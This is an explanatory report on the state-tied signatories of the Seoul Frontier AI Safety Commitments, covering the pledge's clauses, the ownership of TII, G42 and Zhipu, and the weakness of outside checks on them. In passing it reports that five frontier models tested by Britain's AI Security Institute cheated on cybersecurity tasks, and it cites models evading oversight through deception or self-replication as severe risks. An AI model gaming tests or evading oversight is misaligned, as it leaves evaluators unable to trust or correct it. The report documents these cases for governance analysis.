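# State-owned and state-linked signatories of the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

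## What the Seoul commitments ask of the companies that signed them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises about severe risks from advanced AI. Sixteen AI developers made them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, and four more joined in February 2025. Each of the twenty promised to publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models.

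Most signatories are private companies, but three are state-tied, a term that covers both state-owned and state-linked signatories. The Technology Innovation Institute is state-owned because it belongs to Abu Dhabi's government. G42, an AI company with links to Abu Dhabi's leadership, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which reportedly has state investors, are state-linked, meaning they are formally companies but state investors or officials have a say in running them. Comparing these three with the private signatories is one way to learn whether a safety pledge holds when a government has a say in running the developer. The comparison has to start from what all the signatories promised.

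### Who announced the pledge and who signed

The Seoul summit followed a first meeting on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The British and South Korean governments co-hosted the Seoul summit and announced the pledge. The original sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI.

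British ministers presented the signatories' geographical spread as the achievement. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), names Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute before giving the full list. It also stresses that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had accepted the strictest promise in the text, to hold back a model whose risks they cannot sufficiently reduce. All three state-tied signatories supplied statements. Kiril Evtimov, G42's group chief technology officer, spoke of "committing to rigorous safety frameworks and transparent governance". Peng Zhang, Zhipu's chief executive, called robust safety measures imperative. Najwa Aaraj, who headed the Technology Innovation Institute, said that it was "committed to open source its large language models". In practice that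 means publishing a model's trained parameters, known as open weights, so that anyone can run and alter it.

Governments issued a separate statement at the summit. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, but not those of the UAE or China. China declined to sign, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation. So the company pledge commits the Technology Innovation Institute but not the government that owns it.

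On 7 February 2025 the UK government added signatories to its official page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian developer Magic, and the Chinese model developers MiniMax and 01.AI. Until then Zhipu had been the only Chinese signatory.

### The promise to publish, and its deadline

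The commitments consist of an opening statement, eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes", and a few definitions. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy from September 2024, contains the full text.

The only promise with a deadline is in the opening statement, where signatories undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, almost nine months after the first sixteen companies signed and three days after the other four joined. The update note on the official page lists the added names but gives no new deadline, so the lack of a framework in mid-February 2025 is weaker evidence against MiniMax, which joined late, than against Zhipu, an original signatory. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had little left to do because they had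 already adopted frameworks, which the pledge drew on. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models.

The opening statement also lists current best practices that signatories say they will implement, but it sets no deadlines for them. They include red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses), protecting unreleased models against theft and insiders, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and giving users ways to recognise AI-generated audio and images.

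Under the commitments, signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future", in which case the companies will explain the changes and their reasons in public updates. A signatory can therefore rewrite its framework, including its thresholds, and stay within the pledge as long as it explains the changes publicly and the new version still meets the eight paragraphs.

### Assessing risk, setting thresholds and stopping

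Outcome 1, on managing risk, takes up the first five paragraphs and holds most of the substance.

Under paragraph I, signatories commit to assessing the risks of their models throughout each model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. It should also consider, as appropriate, results from outside evaluators and the signatory's home government.

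Under Paragraph II, each signatory sets its own thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the developer adequately reduced it. A signatory may define them by a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use. No paragraph lists the severe risks, but METR found that published frameworks most often deal with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Anthropic, for instance, set one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

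Signatories should explain how they arrived at their thresholds, give specific examples of situations that would be intolerable, and take input from "trusted actors", including the home government as appropriate. The thresholds should also be consistent with international agreements that the home government has joined. Under the closing definitions, it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a threshold such as "unacceptable harm to society" would be too vague.

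Paragraph III obliges signatories to say how they will keep risks within the thresholds. Its examples are changes to the model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights, since anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. No paragraph covers weights that a developer releases on purpose. This gap matters because a developer cannot take back published weights if it later discovers a danger, and because the Technology Innovation Institute was not the only signatory to favour publishing weights. Nick Clegg of Meta, a private signatory, praised open release in the same press release.

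Paragraph IV covers what happens if a model reaches a threshold anyway. The developer continues only if it assesses that the risk remaining after its safeguards would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the signatory commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) calls this a strong pre-commitment which ensures that preventing an emergency takes precedence over commercial pressure to deploy. "Ensures" seems too strong, because the same developer chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and estimates the remaining risk. A company that is in a hurry, or whose owner is, could compromise at any of these steps and never trigger the commitment to stop.

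Paragraph V adds a duty to keep investing in all of the above, including ways of checking whether the safeguards still suffice.

### Responsibility and transparency

In paragraph VI, the only paragraph of Outcome 2, signatories commit to following the first five paragraphs, and to building internal systems of accountability, assigning roles and responsibilities, and providing enough resources to do so. The text does not specify how independent the people in these roles should be of management or shareholders.

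Outcome 3 is transparency. In paragraph VII, signatories promise to tell the public how they are implementing the first six paragraphs, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". A signatory therefore has to weigh commercial sensitivity against the benefit to the public, but it makes that judgment itself and nobody reviews it. It should still share what it withholds with trusted actors, such as its home government.

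This exception limits how much detail a signatory discloses. It does not seem to excuse a signatory from publishing a framework, because the promise to publish is separate, in the opening statement, and has no exception.

Under Paragraph VIII, signatories commit to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing their models, their framework and their adherence to it. A developer can meet this commitment by stating that no outsiders take part.

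The commitments use "will" for what signatories do on their own, such as assessing risks and setting thresholds, and "should" for most of their contact with outsiders, often with "as appropriate" added.

### "Frontier AI" and "home government"

The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that matches or exceeds "the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Because this threshold rises as the best models improve, a developer that falls behind could argue that it has no frontier models and therefore no duties under the commitments. The text names nobody to settle the matter.

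That argument looks weak for the promise to publish. All the signatories knew how good their models were when they signed, and the UK government announced that they would "each publish safety frameworks" where they had not done so already. The argument is stronger for the later steps, because a developer whose models are far from the frontier has little to test against its thresholds. Such a developer could honestly publish a short framework that explains this.

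A home government is the government of the country where the signatory has its headquarters, regardless of who owns the signatory. The Technology Innovation Institute and G42 have the UAE's government as their home government, and Zhipu has China's. The same definition applies to Microsoft and to a state-owned laboratory, and the text does not cover cases where the trusted outsider is also the owner.

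### No penalty for breaking the pledge

The Seoul commitments contain no penalties, inspections or complaints procedure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, considers them together with the promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, and concludes that the only form of accountability under both is self-reporting without outside verification. Its example is OpenAI, which in mid-2024 dissolved its team working on how to control future, far more capable AI, and faced no consequence under any pledge. The example does not fit the Seoul text perfectly, because the text does not require companies to keep any particular team. The closest provision is the one on "sufficient resources" in paragraph VI, and no body exists to rule on whether OpenAI still met it.

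Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the first international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge in the British government's press release but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reports that the British technology ministry, when asked when it would push for mandatory commitments, replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". There was already reason to doubt that voluntary agreements were enough. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the British government test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given that access.

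Some places have since adopted binding rules. Zhang and colleagues describe a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to one million dollars. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to three million dollars for repeat violations. In the European Union, developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with binding duties under the AI Act.

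International pledges have stayed voluntary, including the two commitments that companies accepted at the New Delhi summit of February 2026, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary, but its text goes further than the Seoul commitments. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the accord asks each company for an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. Its six signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, so it offers no comparison between private and state-tied developers. The Seoul commitments allow that comparison because both kinds of developer signed the same text.

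### What the state-tied signatories can test

The Technology Innovation Institute, G42 and Zhipu can show whether developers that already have ties to a state will make a safety pledge and then keep it. The commitment to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check, because it had a deadline and checking it needs no inside knowledge. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether a signatory, state-linked or private, tested its models honestly or would really stop developing or deploying a model if the risks were too high.

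The three state-tied signatories are a small sample, and they differ from the private signatories in more than ownership. They come from two countries, and the developers vary in size and in how close their models are to the frontier. Several private signatories also published no framework. A missing framework at a state-tied signatory is therefore weak evidence that the state was the cause.

The state-owned and state-linked signatories also don't directly show whether a private company's pledge would survive a later state takeover. The state was already involved when these developers signed, and whoever had a say in running them could have objected beforehand. A government that seized or bought a private signatory would inherit a promise it had never agreed to, perhaps in an emergency and perhaps because it wanted the models that the promise held back. The Seoul text has no clause on a change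 of owner. At most, a new owner would face the undertaking to explain changes in public, which carries no penalty.

The existing cases offer indirect evidence on that question, and a broken pledge is more informative than a kept one. If a state-tied developer ignores a pledge it accepted freely, there is less reason to expect restraint from a government that never accepted it. We learn little about a takeover if the developer keeps the pledge, since the state may have allowed the signature only because the promise did not require it to give anything up.

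## Who owns and controls the signatories tied to states

A government needs some control over a developer to make it keep or drop a safety pledge, but shareholdings are a poor guide to that control at the three state-tied signatories. The Technology Innovation Institute has no shares, and Abu Dhabi's government controls it completely. G42 has several shareholders, whose stakes are mostly undisclosed, and a senior member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family chairs it. Zhipu AI has sold shares to ten funds that include government money, but its founders still run it.

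This section distinguishes four kinds of tie between a developer and a state. Legal ownership means that a government body holds most of the developer's capital, or has the developer inside its own structure, and so can replace the management. Minority investment gives a state fund votes, and sometimes the right to nominate a director or approve a budget, but other shareholders can outvote it. Control by officials means that people with government posts chair the developer or choose who does, and can steer it however the shares are divided. Dependence means that the developer relies on the state for contracts or computing power it could not easily replace.

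Abu Dhabi's statistics law, *Law 5 of 2021* (SCAD, 2021), can be used to test for state ownership. It counts departments, authorities, councils, funds and anything else affiliated to the government as governmental entities. It defines a governmental company as one in which the government or its entities contribute more than 50% of the capital. The Technology Innovation Institute clearly counts as governmental under this law. G42 may well not, although officials are far more visible there.

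### The Technology Innovation Institute

The institute, which makes the Falcon language models, is the applied-research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, which belongs to Abu Dhabi, one of the UAE's seven emirates. Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan, then the UAE's president, created the council in May 2020 as ruler of Abu Dhabi, by Law No. 14 of 2020. According to the state news agency WAM (2020), the council is an independent legal entity affiliated to the Abu Dhabi Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet. The chairman of the Executive Council appoints the research council's board. *Khalifa bin Zayed issues law establishing Advanced Technology Research Council*, from the institute's sister organisation ASPIRE, gives the same account of the council's legal status.

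Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, Abu Dhabi's crown prince, makes those appointments. Gulf Today's *UAE President establishes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2024) identifies him as chairman of the Executive Council. Control therefore passes from the ruler to a cabinet under his son, then to the board of the research council, and then to the institute. Funding takes the same route, since the institute has no outside shareholders.

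The council's status as an "independent legal entity" lets it sign contracts and hold property in its own name, but does not protect it from the people who appoint its board. When Najwa Aaraj, the institute's chief executive, backed the Seoul commitments in 2024, she was speaking for a body whose superiors were all part of one government. A private signatory's management at least has to answer to shareholders, some of whom might object in public if the company quietly dropped a promise.

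### G42

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs G42. He is deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the UAE's president, and Fortune (2024) reported that he was also the country's national security adviser. G42 started in 2018 under his Royal Group, a private holding company, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. Mubadala, an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi's government, took a stake in 2020. The American investment firm Silver Lake paid $800 million for a stake in 2021, a few months after Mubadala announced a $2 billion investment in a Silver Lake fund. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024, the month before G42 signed the pledge.

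Outsiders cannot work out ownership percentages from this history because G42 rarely discloses figures for investments in its shares. Ithildin, an online dossier, describes a chain of holding companies from Sheikh Tahnoon through Royal Group to G42. This fits the company's origins, but an unsigned dossier is thin evidence, so Royal Group's control is a reasonable guess and not an established fact. If the guess is right, G42 is not a governmental company under the statistics law, because its main owner is a sheikh's private holding company. That legal distinction matters less in practice because Sheikh Tahnoon is also the deputy ruler.

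The board is much easier to describe. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* lists those who took part in the company's year-end review of 2025. Besides Sheikh Tahnoon they were:

- Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala
- Jassem Al Zaabi, who chaired Abu Dhabi's finance department when Silver Lake invested
- Brad Smith, president of Microsoft
- Egon Durban, co-chief executive of Silver Lake
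- Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive
- Martin Edelman, G42's general counsel

Most of G42's directors were already on the board in 2021, when Silver Lake invested and listed Sheikh Tahnoon, Al Mubarak, Al Zaabi and Xiao as directors. Microsoft's seat lets a large foreign company see how G42 is run, but the same official account describes Microsoft as a minority shareholder. It also puts Microsoft's investment at $15.2 billion, which covers the company's spending across the UAE as well as its G42 shares.

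G42's directors also help make the emirate's AI policy. In January 2024 the ruler set up an Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, responsible for policy on research, infrastructure and investment. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law* names Sheikh Tahnoon as chairman and Sheikh Khaled as his deputy. The other members, according to Zawya's *New council to develop and implement AI policies in Abu Dhabi*, were Al Mubarak, Al Zaabi, Xiao and Faisal Al Bannai. Four of the six sit on G42's board. The other two have had authority over the Technology Innovation Institute through its parent council. Sheikh Khaled appoints that council's board, and Al Bannai was its secretary-general.

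When first appointed, the body that sets AI policy in Abu Dhabi consisted entirely of people who direct one of the emirate's two signatories or oversee the other. This weakens the comparison in one respect, because if both developers kept the pledge, or both ignored it, that would be closer to one observation than two.

MGX is a state-backed Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI. Mubadala and G42 were its founding partners in 2024, and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it. Its clearest financial link to G42 is Khazna, a large data centre operator in which G42 is the majority shareholder. MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders* reports that both investors bought minority stakes in Khazna after the telecoms group e& agreed to sell its 40% for $2.2 billion. MGX's stake in Khazna does not give it a stake in G42 itself.

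Government business matters to G42 too. At the year-end meeting, its board planned to deploy AI agents in government services, healthcare and finance, and to keep expanding what it calls sovereign-grade computing. G42 supplies computing power to the state, so each depends on the other. The state would find it awkward to lose G42, which may give the company's managers some room to act independently, though hardly against their own chairman's wishes.

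### Zhipu AI

A team from Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing, founded Zhipu (legally Knowledge Atlas Technology) in 2019. Its ownership is the best documented of the three because its Hong Kong listing on 8 January 2026 made its shareholders public.

Five of the founders and three partnerships that hold shares for founders and staff form the largest bloc, having agreed in April 2023 to vote together. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) puts their combined holding at 29.8% in July 2026, falling to 28.6% if a planned sale of new shares went through in full. The group includes the chairman, Liu Debing, the chief executive, Peng Zhang, and Li Juanzi, all of whom sit on the nine-member board that Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Clarification Announcement* (2026) lists.

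Government money came mostly from cities and districts. Each of the ten funds below got about two-thirds or more of its capital from government bodies. The amounts are what each fund paid Zhipu for new shares, and the stakes are as of the end of December 2025, just before the listing.

| Government behind the money | Fund | Manager | Paid in (million yuan) | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuqing district, Tianjin | Haihe Fuxin Youda | Private | 950 | 3.90% |
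| Haidian district, Beijing | Zhongguancun Science City | State | 500 | 2.05% |
| Zhuhai | Zhuhai Huafa | State | 500 | 2.05% |
| Pudong district, Shanghai | Zhihui Linghang | Private | 500 | 2.05% |
| Beijing | Beijing AI industry fund | State and private | 400 | 1.98% |
| National social security fund | Zhongguancun innovation fund | Private | 229 | 1.66% |
| Hangzhou | Hangzhou Chengtou | State | 350 | 1.44% |
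| Daxing district, Beijing | Daxing industrial fund | State | 300 | 1.23% |
| Chengdu's high-tech zone | High-tech Orinno | State | 300 | 1.23% |
| Xiamen | Junlian Jinfan | Private | 50 | 0.44% |

Together the ten funds held about 18%. New shares have since diluted that to roughly 16%, and the funds cannot sell before January 2027. The 18% excludes two smaller holdings. A venture firm under Hunan province's government manages a fund that holds another 2%, but the fund's money comes from many investors. The venture arm of Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, held 1.2%.

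The ten funds' share of the money Zhipu raised was much larger than their share of the votes. They paid in almost half of the 8.4 billion yuan raised before listing, about 4.1 billion, but got only 18% of the company because they invested late, when shares were expensive. Investors in 2021 paid the equivalent of 6.65 yuan a share, and those in the last round paid 60.52. Zhipu badly needed the money, since its 2024 loss was more than nine times its revenue.

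Press announcements give these sums less precisely. DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* (2025) reports that two Shanghai state investors, Pudong Venture Capital and Zhangjiang Group, jointly invested 1 billion yuan. The fund financed by Pudong's government bodies paid half that, 500 million yuan, for its Zhipu shares. Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) also lists Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Beijing among that year's backers.

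The Standard's *US blacklisted Zhipu AI gets fresh funding from Chinese state firm* describes Chinese cities competing to back promising AI companies, in a sector that Beijing sees as crucial to its rivalry with the United States. This suggests industrial policy more than a plan for joint control. Nine local funds and one national fund also do not form a bloc unless the central government tells them to act together.

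All ten funds invested in Zhipu through financing rounds that closed after it signed in May 2024, the earliest in August 2024. It is reasonable to assume that the state was already involved in the two Abu Dhabi developers when they signed, but that assumption is weak for Zhipu. Of the three, Zhipu comes closest to having made the pledge before acquiring state shareholders. Those shareholders took a minority stake and left the founders in charge, so their entry was far from a takeover.

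Before the listing, Zhipu's outside investors as a group had special rights, including the right to nominate directors, and they approved its annual budget. Those rights ended when the shares began trading. Money from ordinary investors has also reduced Zhipu's need for state funds. In July 2026, Zhipu agreed to a share sale to raise up to HK$31.4 billion, several times what the ten funds had put in.

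The state may also have influence over Zhipu through contracts and computing power. Zhipu sells to public bodies, for example systems that monitor bus traffic and inspect roads and bridges, but the state's share of its revenue is unclear. It also relies heavily on outside providers for computing power. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu and nine subsidiaries on its Entity List, which bars them from buying American technology without a licence. This probably makes Chinese suppliers and the Chinese government's goodwill more important to Zhipu than any single shareholder.

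### The four ties side by side

| | Legal ownership | Minority investment | Officials in charge | Dependence on state contracts or computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute | Complete, through a government council | None, as it has no shares | Yes, the crown prince appoints its parent's board | Very high, since the state is its parent and funder |
| G42 | No state majority disclosed | Mubadala, size undisclosed | Yes, the chairman and other directors | Considerable, though the state also relies on G42 |
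| Zhipu AI | None | About 16%, spread over ten funds | None known | Some public customers, and a likely need for Chinese computing power |

The institute and G42 differ most in the first column and least in the third. The third column probably matters more for a safety pledge, because an official who chairs an organization can quickly have a model released or held back, whereas a shareholder usually has to persuade a board. On this evidence, G42 is closer to the institute than its legal form suggests, and Zhipu is the outlier.

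### Where state-linked ends and private begins

Several signatories that usually count as private also have public investors. South Korea's National Pension Service has long held between 7% and 10% of both Samsung Electronics and Naver, the country's largest search company, and has been Naver's largest shareholder. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, took part in several of Mistral's funding rounds, and the French armed forces are a Mistral customer. OpenAI and xAI took money in 2024 from MGX, a state-backed investment firm in Abu Dhabi. If any state money made a signatory state-linked, the category would cover much of the list and the comparison would no longer be useful.

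The size of a state-linked stake does not by itself show how much control the state has. South Korea's National Pension Service holds a larger stake in Naver than any single state fund holds in Zhipu. A pension fund may not always vote as a neutral investor. In 2015 the country's health minister pressed the service to support a merger of two Samsung affiliates, which strengthened the founding family's control of the group. The courts later convicted him of abusing his power. The case shows that a government can use a minority stake to get the outcome it wants, but also that South Korean law treats this as a crime.

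This comparison counts a signatory as state-linked if officials chair or direct it, or if state investors whose funding matters to its survival have helped choose its directors or approve its budget. Voting at the annual meeting is not enough. G42 clearly meets the first condition. Zhipu met the second from late 2024 until its listing, a period that includes the February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework. Mistral is the hardest private company to classify, because early investors in start-ups often get similar rights. But Bpifrance was one backer among many, and private investors led Mistral's large rounds.

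A stricter reader could fairly class Zhipu as private, at least from January 2026. It has no controlling state shareholder and no official in charge. Much of the case for treating it differently from Naver rests on the Chinese government's wider power over Chinese companies. But that power applies equally to MiniMax and 01.AI, which count as private here. Any difference that appears only at Zhipu is therefore as likely to reflect its country as its shareholders. Without Zhipu, the state-tied group would be two developers from a single emirate, with the same few people at the top of both.

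## What the commitments leave to governments, and what changes when the government is the owner

Four of the eight paragraphs in the Seoul commitments give governments a role. Governments can supply test results, advise on thresholds, receive confidential information and help to assess a developer from outside. Microsoft's home government would do this as an outsider, but the Technology Innovation Institute would be dealing with a government much closer to its owner. The institute may therefore have fewer outside checks than a private signatory.

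### The clauses that mention governments

| Paragraph | What governments can do | Who else can do it |
|---|---|---|
| I, risk assessment | Supply test results, or choose other bodies to supply them | Independent evaluators |
| II, thresholds | Advise on thresholds, which should also fit the international agreements they have joined | Other trusted actors (advice only) |
| VII, confidential information | Receive details that the signatory keeps from the public | Other trusted actors, or a body the government appoints |
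| VIII, outside involvement | Help to assess the models, the safety framework and whether the signatory follows it | Civil society, academics, the public |

Most of the government's role is optional. The words "as appropriate" qualify its part in paragraphs I and VII and its advice under paragraph II, and under paragraph VIII signatories commit only to explaining what outsiders do. The clause on international agreements has no such qualifier.

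A home government can also choose who checks a signatory. The full text in AGORA refers to "other bodies their governments deem appropriate" in paragraph I and to an "appointed body" in paragraph VII. This could bring in examiners whom a private company would not have picked, but if the signatory is state-owned, the owner could end up picking the examiner of its own developer.

The other clauses also have less effect under state ownership. A private company takes a risk when it gives its home government confidential test results, because a regulator might act on them. The Technology Innovation Institute's parent council can presumably demand such results already, so paragraph VII adds little. When the people who appoint the council's board give advice on thresholds, it is hard to distinguish from an instruction. And since paragraph VIII counts governments among "external actors" without excluding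 owners, the institute could name Abu Dhabi's government as its outside participant and still comply with the wording.

But Paragraph VIII refers to governments in general, not only home governments. A British or South Korean agency could help assess a model from the UAE.

### Which international statements the UAE and China have signed

The clause on international agreements matters only if the home government has joined agreements with some content. The UAE and China have signed most of the main summit statements on AI:

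| Statement | UAE | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | No | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Yes | No |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes |

The Seoul Ministerial Statement comes closest to setting a threshold. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to it the day after the companies made their pledge. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they accepted that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example through deception or self-replication. They also planned to develop proposals for shared thresholds before the Paris summit.

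China took part in that day's talks but did not sign. The UAE signed, so the home government of the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 has publicly accepted two examples of severe risk. A safety framework from either developer that ignored both examples would be hard to reconcile with paragraph II.

The other statements are less specific. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories agree that developers of unusually powerful AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, without agreeing on how much risk is too much. China and the UAE are both among the countries behind the Paris statement, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reports that 86 countries, including the US, China and the UAE, back the New Delhi Declaration.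 Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the declaration contains no concrete commitments.

Older treaties probably give the clause more force than any AI summit has. The ministerial statement mentions the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, to which the UAE and China are both parties. The conventions bind states and predate modern AI, but a threshold that allowed a model to help build such weapons would presumably conflict with them.

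### The argument about lost independence

The case that state ownership weakens the pledge has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The Seoul commitments rely on home governments to check signatories from outside.
2. A state-owned signatory's home government is its owner.
3. An owner's check on its own developer is not independent.
4. So a state-owned signatory has fewer outside checks under the pledge than a private one.

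A signatory could leave its home government out entirely without clearly breaking the commitments, by using independent evaluators for every test and taking advice on thresholds from academics. It could also do nearly all the checking itself, which private signatories have good reason to prefer. Zhang and colleagues cite Schuett's argument that the high cost of pausing development creates strong incentives for superficial compliance.

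Governments play a larger part in practice. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic has promised to notify the US government when a model needs security above the second of its graded levels. Google DeepMind says it will inform the appropriate authorities when a model reaches one of its critical capability levels. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests leading models itself. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the institute had tested five of them for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. If the British government had owned the developers, the institute would have had more reason to withhold that result.

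But these checks depend on goodwill, and a home government can interfere with them. The US government's own tests of models' hacking abilities are voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the British institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with the institute before release. By 11 October the administration had reversed that decision, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites the Telegraph.

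A government can cut a private signatory off from an outside check without controlling the company. A government that owns the developer could do the same by instructing management, and newspapers would be less likely to hear about it. Outside checks on state-owned signatories are therefore weaker, though those on private signatories are also weak.

### Who could check the two Abu Dhabi developers

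The emirate of Abu Dhabi owns the Technology Innovation Institute, but the institute's home government under the pledge is, strictly speaking, the UAE's federal government. Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed heads both governments, as ruler of Abu Dhabi and president of the UAE. However, the federal prime minister is the ruler of Dubai, and a federal agency under his cabinet could in principle be fairly independent of Abu Dhabi.

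The newest federal agency is the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which the prime minister approved in June 2026. It reports to the cabinet, and Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, chairs it. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, it proposes legislation, sets standards and leads the national AI strategy, and also works to increase the digital economy's share of GDP. Its compliance role covers federal entities, so it does not seem to cover the institute, which belongs to an emirate, or G42, which is a company.

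The authority's power over private companies is also unsettled. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) that the UAE still lacks the detailed regulations needed to apply its 2021 data protection law. The firm expects the authority to take this on, but does not know how soon.

The UAE Cyber Security Council, which the federal cabinet agreed to establish in 2020, is better placed to test models. In May 2026 it set up a National AI Test and Validation Lab with the American networking company Cisco and the Emirati company Open Innovation AI. Open Innovation AI (2026) says the lab is already running, that developers based in the UAE can submit models before release, and that models that pass will receive a national certification mark.

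The lab's tests cover resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), data leaks, tampering with model weights, and the risks of letting AI agents use tools. These tests mostly show whether a system is secure enough for a bank or ministry to use, not whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the kind of risk a safety framework has to address. The lab could add tests for such risks, but a certification mark today provides little information about them.

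The lab's independence is doubtful too. *H.E. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti*, a profile from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says that the Cyber Security Council's chairman also manages a national data centre under the Supreme Council for National Security. The UAE Cabinet's *President names Tahnoun bin Zayed as National Security Advisor* records that Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, was appointed to that role with a direct line to the chairman of the same Supreme Council. The Cyber Security Council is also a customer of the Technology Innovation Institute's parent. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE Cyber Security Council partners with ATRC* describes an agreement under which the council will deploy security products that draw on the institute's cryptography. The lab's staff would therefore be testing models from organisations whose leaders their own chairman works with, though this does not prove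 that they would go easy on either developer.

Within Abu Dhabi, AI's regulators and developers are hardly separate. The emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council both regulates AI and directs funding to it, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues resolution*. The council grew from six members at its founding in January 2024 to eleven in October 2025, which slightly dilutes the two developers' presence. But Sheikh Tahnoon still chairs it, and Peng Xiao of G42 and Faisal Al Bannai of the institute's parent council are still members.

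*A Strategic AI Safety Imperative* (2025), a policy brief from the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai, argues for a UAE AI safety institute. It counts the scale of state investment through G42 and the fund MGX among the country's advantages, but those investments would create a conflict of interest for an institute that had to test G42's models.

### Who could check Zhipu

China has more bodies that could check Zhipu, and they are more separate from its investors. The Cyberspace Administration of China is a central regulator, and the cities and districts behind most of Zhipu's state money have no authority over it, though all of them ultimately answer to the same party leadership. Zhang and colleagues also cite an article in the Columbia Journal of Transnational Law on the tensions that arise because the Chinese government is policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator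 at once. Still, a district fund that holds 2% of Zhipu as an investment is poorly placed to get a model past the regulator.

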